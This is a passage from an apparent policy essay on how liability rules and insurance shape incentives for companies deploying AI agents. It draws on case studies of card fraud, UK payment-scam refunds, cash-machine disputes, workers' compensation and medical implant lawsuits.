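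If the insurer cannot see whether a company has the safeguard, it has to charge every company the same premium. The safeguard then does not reduce the premium, so the company drops it, and the premium settles at $100,000. Even a strictly liable company with $8 million, which would have bought the safeguard without insurance, has no reason to buy it once insured. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, likewise finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe care and to weaken it when they cannot.

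Letting companies choose whether to insure doesn't work well either. A strictly liable company with $3 million has an expected cost of $30,000 a year if it buys neither insurance nor the safeguard, and $80,000 if it buys both. So the companies least able to pay for a failure have the least reason to insure against it, unless they are very averse to risk.

To judge how careful a company is, insurers can test its agent before setting a premium and audit it during the year. They can also make cover conditional on a transfer limit. Shavell expects premiums to reflect safety devices more easily than conduct such as staff training. Insurers, like courts, may therefore reward a transfer limit more readily than careful reading of logs. Strict conditions can leave victims unpaid, because the insurer may refuse a claim if the company switched the limit off. A compulsory scheme could avoid this by requiring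 the insurer to pay the victim first and letting it recover what it can from the company afterwards.

A deductible, the part of each loss that the insured company pays itself, would not be enough for small companies, because it would have to be $7.5 million to make the first safeguard worthwhile without a premium discount. If an insurer excludes AI losses, a wealthy deployer has to pay for them itself and has more reason to be careful, but a company with few assets is judgment-proof again.

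Much of today's insurance may weaken deployers' incentive to take care. In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Douglas cites a recent report that found more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks comes from "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither include nor exclude AI explicitly. Douglas describes this risk as unpriced. A deployer with such a policy may be insured against its agent's mistakes without getting a discount for testing the agent. In a 2026 survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had AI-related losses.

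Lior, who advises an insurer, told Douglas that existing policies for malpractice, technology errors and cyber risks could cover AI losses. Cyber insurance started with exclusions, but Lior doubts that AI insurance will develop the same way, because AI is a general-purpose technology. Insurers disagree about the approach, and Lior expects many to revise their policies only after a major loss.

*Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes that insurers tie premiums to safety standards and certification, and that governments make cover compulsory for some uses of AI. It bases this on car insurance, where insurers commonly offer discounts for safe driving. The comparison makes it plausible that insurers could improve AI agents, but doesn't show that they have.

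Weil and colleagues also warn that many agents may depend on the same few models and so could fail together. If 1,000 companies each paid the $20,000 premium, the insurer would collect $20 million, enough to cover the two failures expected in an average year. A faulty model update that caused 100 failures at once would cost the insurer $1 billion.

For disasters too large to insure, Weil and colleagues propose expanding punitive damages and also discuss liability for near misses. Suppose the payments company has near misses ten times as often as the $10 million failure, and the first safeguard reduces both by four-fifths. If courts charged $1 million for each near miss, the company would expect to pay $100,000 a year without the safeguard and $20,000 with it. A company with just over $1 million would then have enough reason to buy the safeguard, if it couldn't hide its near misses.

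## What happened when liability was moved in other industries

No study yet seems to measure how a liability rule changed the reliability of AI agents in use. The closest in subject is a simulation. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) gave groups of AI agents the same goals and task and changed only the rule about which agents bore the consequences. With agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one such change moved their behaviour by 60 percentage points relative to a cooperative benchmark, though several of the patterns reversed with other models. But the simulation did not include companies that deploy agents, and those companies are what liability law acts on.

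Four American and British cases from other industries offer evidence of how companies respond when the cost of frauds or accidents moves from one party to another. A change in the legal rule caused the move in only some of these cases.

| Change | Who mostly paid before | Who paid afterwards | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit bank cards, US, 2015 | The bank that issued the card | The shop, if the card had a chip and the shop could not read it | The payer, under the card networks' own rules |
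| Payment scams, UK, 2024 | The victim, or the victim's bank if it followed a voluntary code | The victim's bank and the bank that received the money, half each | The rule, the payer and the ease of claiming |
| Workplace injuries, US states, 1911–21 | The worker, unless the employer was negligent | The employer, for part of the lost wages | The rule and the size of the bill |
| Medical implant materials, US, 1990 | The implant maker | The implant maker and possibly its supplier | Whom patients sued |

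### Chip cards and the shops that could not read them

A chip card creates a new code for each purchase, which makes it very hard to copy. To get American banks and shops to adopt chips, card networks such as Visa and Mastercard announced in 2011 and 2012 that they would change who paid for counterfeit fraud. From October 2015, a shop had to pay if the customer's bank had issued a chip card and the shop's terminal could not read it. If both sides had the technology, or neither did, the bank still paid. When only one side had adopted chips, the loss fell on the side that had not, much as it would under a rule that makes the cheapest cost avoider pay.

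Shops and banks bought the equipment. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) reports that chip payments grew from less than 5% of in-person credit and ordinary debit card payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. Counterfeit fraud fell at first, from $3 billion in 2015 to $2.6 billion in 2016 (Federal Reserve, 2018).

Petrol stations provide a rough comparison, because the liability shift applied to their shops years before their pumps. (Hayashi dates the change at the pumps to October 2020, while CMSPI, a payments consultancy, dates it to April 2021 in *EMV Liability Shift*.) Visa found that counterfeit fraud fell by 46% in a year inside stations with chip terminals, where 84% of transactions were chip-enabled. At the pumps, where only 6% of transactions were chip-enabled, it rose by 36%. The gap probably overstates what chips achieved, since some criminals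 may have moved from the shops to the pumps. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, also found that fraud claims against petrol stations rose in the first year, and suspected that criminals were exploiting the old magnetic stripes while they still could.

The longer record is less encouraging. Hayashi measures debit card fraud in cents per $100 of in-person spending, and the rates differ sharply between networks that traditionally relied on signatures, such as Visa and Mastercard, and smaller networks that relied on PINs.

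| Type of fraud | Network | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | Signature | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Counterfeit cards | PIN | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Lost or stolen cards | Signature | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Lost or stolen cards | PIN | 1.1 | 1.6 |

On the signature networks, counterfeit fraud fell to 6.6 cents in 2017 and then rose again. Hayashi suggests that criminals used hidden readers to copy more cards and put deliberately damaged chips on the fakes so that terminals would read the magnetic stripe instead. A chip doesn't stop a thief who has the real card, and these networks did not require a PIN.

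Moving liability for card fraud at first largely changed who paid for it. Hayashi and colleagues found that shops' losses from in-person fraud on signature-based cards rose sixfold in the first year, although total in-person fraud did not rise. A shop could avoid almost all of these losses by installing a chip terminal, because it lost about 0.02 cents per $100 on chip payments and more than 9 cents per $100 on magnetic-stripe payments.

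That is how a negligence rule with a very clear standard should work. Shops had a strong reason to buy the terminal and little reason to do anything more about counterfeit cards. If the law excused any deployer that used a certified agent, certified agents would probably spread just as quickly, but deployers would gain little from catching the errors that certification missed. An agent's certificate would also go out of date much sooner than a card terminal's. When the card rule changed, some small and medium-sized shops had installed terminals but were still waiting for certification, so they went on paying for fraud. A deployer whose agent changes every month could spend most of its time waiting for certification.

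### British banks and payment scams

In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, for instance by posing as a builder who is owed a deposit. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims up to £85,000, however careful the firms were. The sender's firm and the recipient's firm each pay half. Firms can deduct up to £100 from a refund and can refuse to refund customers who took too little care, unless the customer was vulnerable.

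The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which compares the rule's first year with April to December 2023.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments a month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |

Frontier Economics estimates that scam losses fell by 21%, or £73 million a year, after adjusting for seasonal variation. The estimate covers only scams that victims reported within six months, so it misses many investment frauds, which can take more than a year to discover.

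The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no true control group. The evaluators looked at which firms improved most. Among the five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size, that rate fell by between 52% and 94%. Among the five that had received the least, it fell by at most 23%, and at some it did not fall at all. This pattern is consistent with liability causing the improvement, since the first group had the most to lose. But firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway, and the first group also had the easiest problems left to fix.

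Comparing firms by how much they had paid before gives more persuasive evidence. In 2023, firms in the voluntary code refunded 68% of their customers' losses, while most others refunded only 17%. In interviews, firms outside the code more often described large new investments, while those in the code mostly described refinements. One firm outside the code said the new liability had prompted a review led by its chief executive. It then built new fraud-detection models and began to hold risky payments, and its losses were about 50% below its forecast. Firms in the code reported the clearest effect on their checks of incoming money, because they had generally paid nothing before when that money came from fraud.

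An even split looked like a poor idea in De Chiara and colleagues' model, because paying for half the harm was not enough to make the deployer check. It worked better here because the recipient's firm went from paying almost nothing to paying half. The split may have reduced the share paid by a bank that had already been refunding most of its customers' losses.

Having to pay refunds seems to have mattered more to the British firms than their reputation did. From October 2023, the regulator published fraud and refund figures for the 14 largest banking groups. Firms used the figures mainly to compare themselves with rivals, and Frontier Economics found no clear sign that customers left the poor performers.

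It is less clear whether the extra effort was worth its cost. Firms spent an additional £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims handling and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. However, scams that sent money abroad, which the rule does not cover, grew from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that growth and slowly reported scams fell as much as the others, the net result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. The evaluators think the true figure is probably higher because scams would have increased without the rule.

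Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers became careless, as some had feared, once they could expect refunds. But only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, so the effect has hardly been tested. Only half of victims sought a refund, so many losses never reached firms, yet firms still improved their controls.

This case is the closest to a support agent, because it involves many fairly small losses and companies that can change their software centrally. Liability might improve an agent's reliability more than it improved protection from scams, because scammers look for a way around each new control, whereas an error such as a wrong refund deadline does not return once the deployer has corrected it for every customer. However, scam victims usually discover their loss eventually and can claim easily. The PSR (2026), the British payments regulator, reports that firms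 closed 82% of claims within five business days. A new liability rule for agents would probably have a weaker effect without a similar claims process.

### Who had to prove what happened at the cash machine

An older banking dispute was over who had to prove what happened, rather than how careful the bank had been. *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Ross Anderson's 1993 survey of how bank security systems go wrong, compared how American and British banks treated customers who denied making a cash withdrawal. American banks had to refund the money unless they could prove that the customer was cheating. British banks insisted that their systems did not make mistakes, and told customers that they were lying or confused, or that a relative had taken the card.

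The American rule led to some false claims, but these cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year. Anderson credits the rule with encouraging banks to improve security, including by installing cameras. In Britain, he argues, bank staff could steal from customers with little fear of being caught, because the bank would blame the customer. British banks also kept no central record of complaints, so they could not see patterns of fraud.

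Nobody seems to have known how often British cash machines went wrong. In June 1992 a Treasury minister put the error rate at no more than two in three million transactions. During a large lawsuit by customers, that figure rose in stages to one in 34,000. Anderson guessed it was one in 10,000.

The customers in that lawsuit had hired Anderson as an expert, and his comparison gives no fraud rates for the two countries. Some of his evidence also counts against a simple contrast between them. By late 1990, only 300 of at least 1,000 American processing centres had bought the secure hardware that Visa and Mastercard expected them to use. The case for the American rule therefore rests more on reasoning than on measured results.

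The logic applies closely to AI agents, though. A deployer that can dismiss complaints by saying the customer must have misread the chat has no reason to count its agent's errors. Courts could remove that excuse by accepting the customer's account whenever the log is missing. But a deployer might then keep logs mainly to defend itself. Anderson's later paper *Liability and Computer Security* argues that many security systems exist at least as much to shed liability as to reduce risk.

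### Workplace injuries

Workers' compensation is the nearest thing to a large-scale switch from negligence to strict liability. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 American states made this switch (Fishback and Kantor, *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, 2000). Before it, injured workers had to prove that their employer was negligent. They could still lose if they had accepted the risk, if a fellow worker had caused the accident or if they had been careless themselves. Afterwards, employers paid for almost any injury at work, but replaced at most about two-thirds of lost wages.

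Employers had to pay much more under the new laws. A family that lost its wage earner could expect about half a year's earnings under negligence, compared with between two and eight years' earnings under the new laws in most states. Any change in safety could therefore be due to the larger payments as much as to the end of the negligence test.

The effects also differed by industry. In 1976, James Chelius found that deaths from machinery, most of them in workplaces, fell in states that adopted workers' compensation laws. Buffum's 1992 reanalysis, which added more control variables, estimated a smaller fall, and the true effect could have been zero. Fishback's study of coal mining in 23 states from 1903 to 1930 found that fatal accident rates were 28% higher under workers' compensation. Buffum put the increase at 19%.

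Fishback and Kantor cannot rule out that better reporting contributed to the rise in recorded deaths, but they think the main reason was how miners worked. Mines paid men by the ton, so a miner earned more if he loaded coal before propping up the roof. Once compensation was assured, he had less reason to take the time to prop it up first. The employer could have prevented roof falls only by sending supervisors to constantly check remote parts of the mine, which cost more than paying the claims. In a factory, a foreman could watch the whole floor and the company could fit guards to the machines.

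Mine owners responded to their higher costs by setting up first-aid teams and safety training. Insurers lowered their premiums for this, but more men died. The insurers had rewarded the precautions they could see, and those did not stop roofs from falling.

A later study, Viscusi and Moore's *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (1989), found a clearer benefit. Using American data from around 1982, it estimated that workplace death rates would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. The system was long established by then, and the estimate comes from how deaths varied with benefit levels. It is good evidence that employers prevent more deaths when deaths cost them more, but it doesn't compare strict liability with negligence. Fishback and Kantor note that most modern studies find higher rates of non-fatal injury where benefits are more generous, perhaps because workers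 report more injuries or take less care.

A support desk looks more like the factory than the mine, because the deployer can see every conversation and correct the agent for all customers at once, and customers gain nothing by being careless about a refund. Human review is closer to the coal mine, because a reviewer paid per conversation earns more by hurrying, and the deployer would need expensive supervision to detect it. Making the deployer pay for errors might then lead to more training but little change in how reviewers work, unless the deployer also changed how it paid them.

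### Suppliers, doctors and medical devices

Suppliers may stop selling to an industry if they can be sued over its products, as happened with medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its product. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits. No legislature had changed the liability rule, but suppliers of materials for every kind of implant now had reason to fear lawsuits, and a growing number stopped selling to implant makers.

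Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the result with American patents from 1985 to 1995. After 1990, patenting of implants other than jaw and breast implants fell by 36% relative to other medical devices. Patient demand for implants might have fallen, so the researchers also compared American firms with foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. American firms' patenting fell relative to foreign firms' too. The suppliers' own polymer patenting did not fall, presumably because implants were a tiny part of their business. Congress exempted most suppliers in 1998, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

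Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. They did not measure how many injuries patients avoided because fewer new devices reached them, so their study doesn't show whether the added liability did more harm than good. They also measured new products rather than the care that companies took with existing ones.

Like DuPont, AI developers sell a general-purpose input to thousands of businesses, some of them small and risky. If courts made developers pay whatever a bankrupt deployer could not, developers might stop serving clinics or start-ups rather than make their models safer for them. In part of Tsoy's model, however, a liable developer passes the cost on to deployers through higher fees, and nothing else changes. Galasso and Luo expect suppliers to withdraw where harm is hard to predict and many customers are small enough to go bankrupt. Neither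 condition fits refund errors at an established shop very well, so a liable developer would probably raise its prices there. It is more likely to stop supplying models for agents that advise patients.

Companies sometimes innovate more when liability is higher. Viscusi and Moore found in 1993 that large American manufacturers with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, although companies with novel products might spend more on both. Medical liability reforms provide a better test, because some states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims and others did not. In a 2017 study, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell significantly on average in the states that reduced it. This fits Hay and Spier's prediction that buyers who face liability pay more for safer products, but the study did not measure patient injuries.

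Lawsuits can also slow product launches without slowing research. Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that after product liability suits, leading device companies introduced fewer new products in the categories involved, even if they had not been sued themselves. Patenting did not slow, and other categories were unaffected. A deployer facing claims might likewise postpone its agent's next update. The delay would protect customers from any new faults in the update, but they would also wait longer for any fixes.
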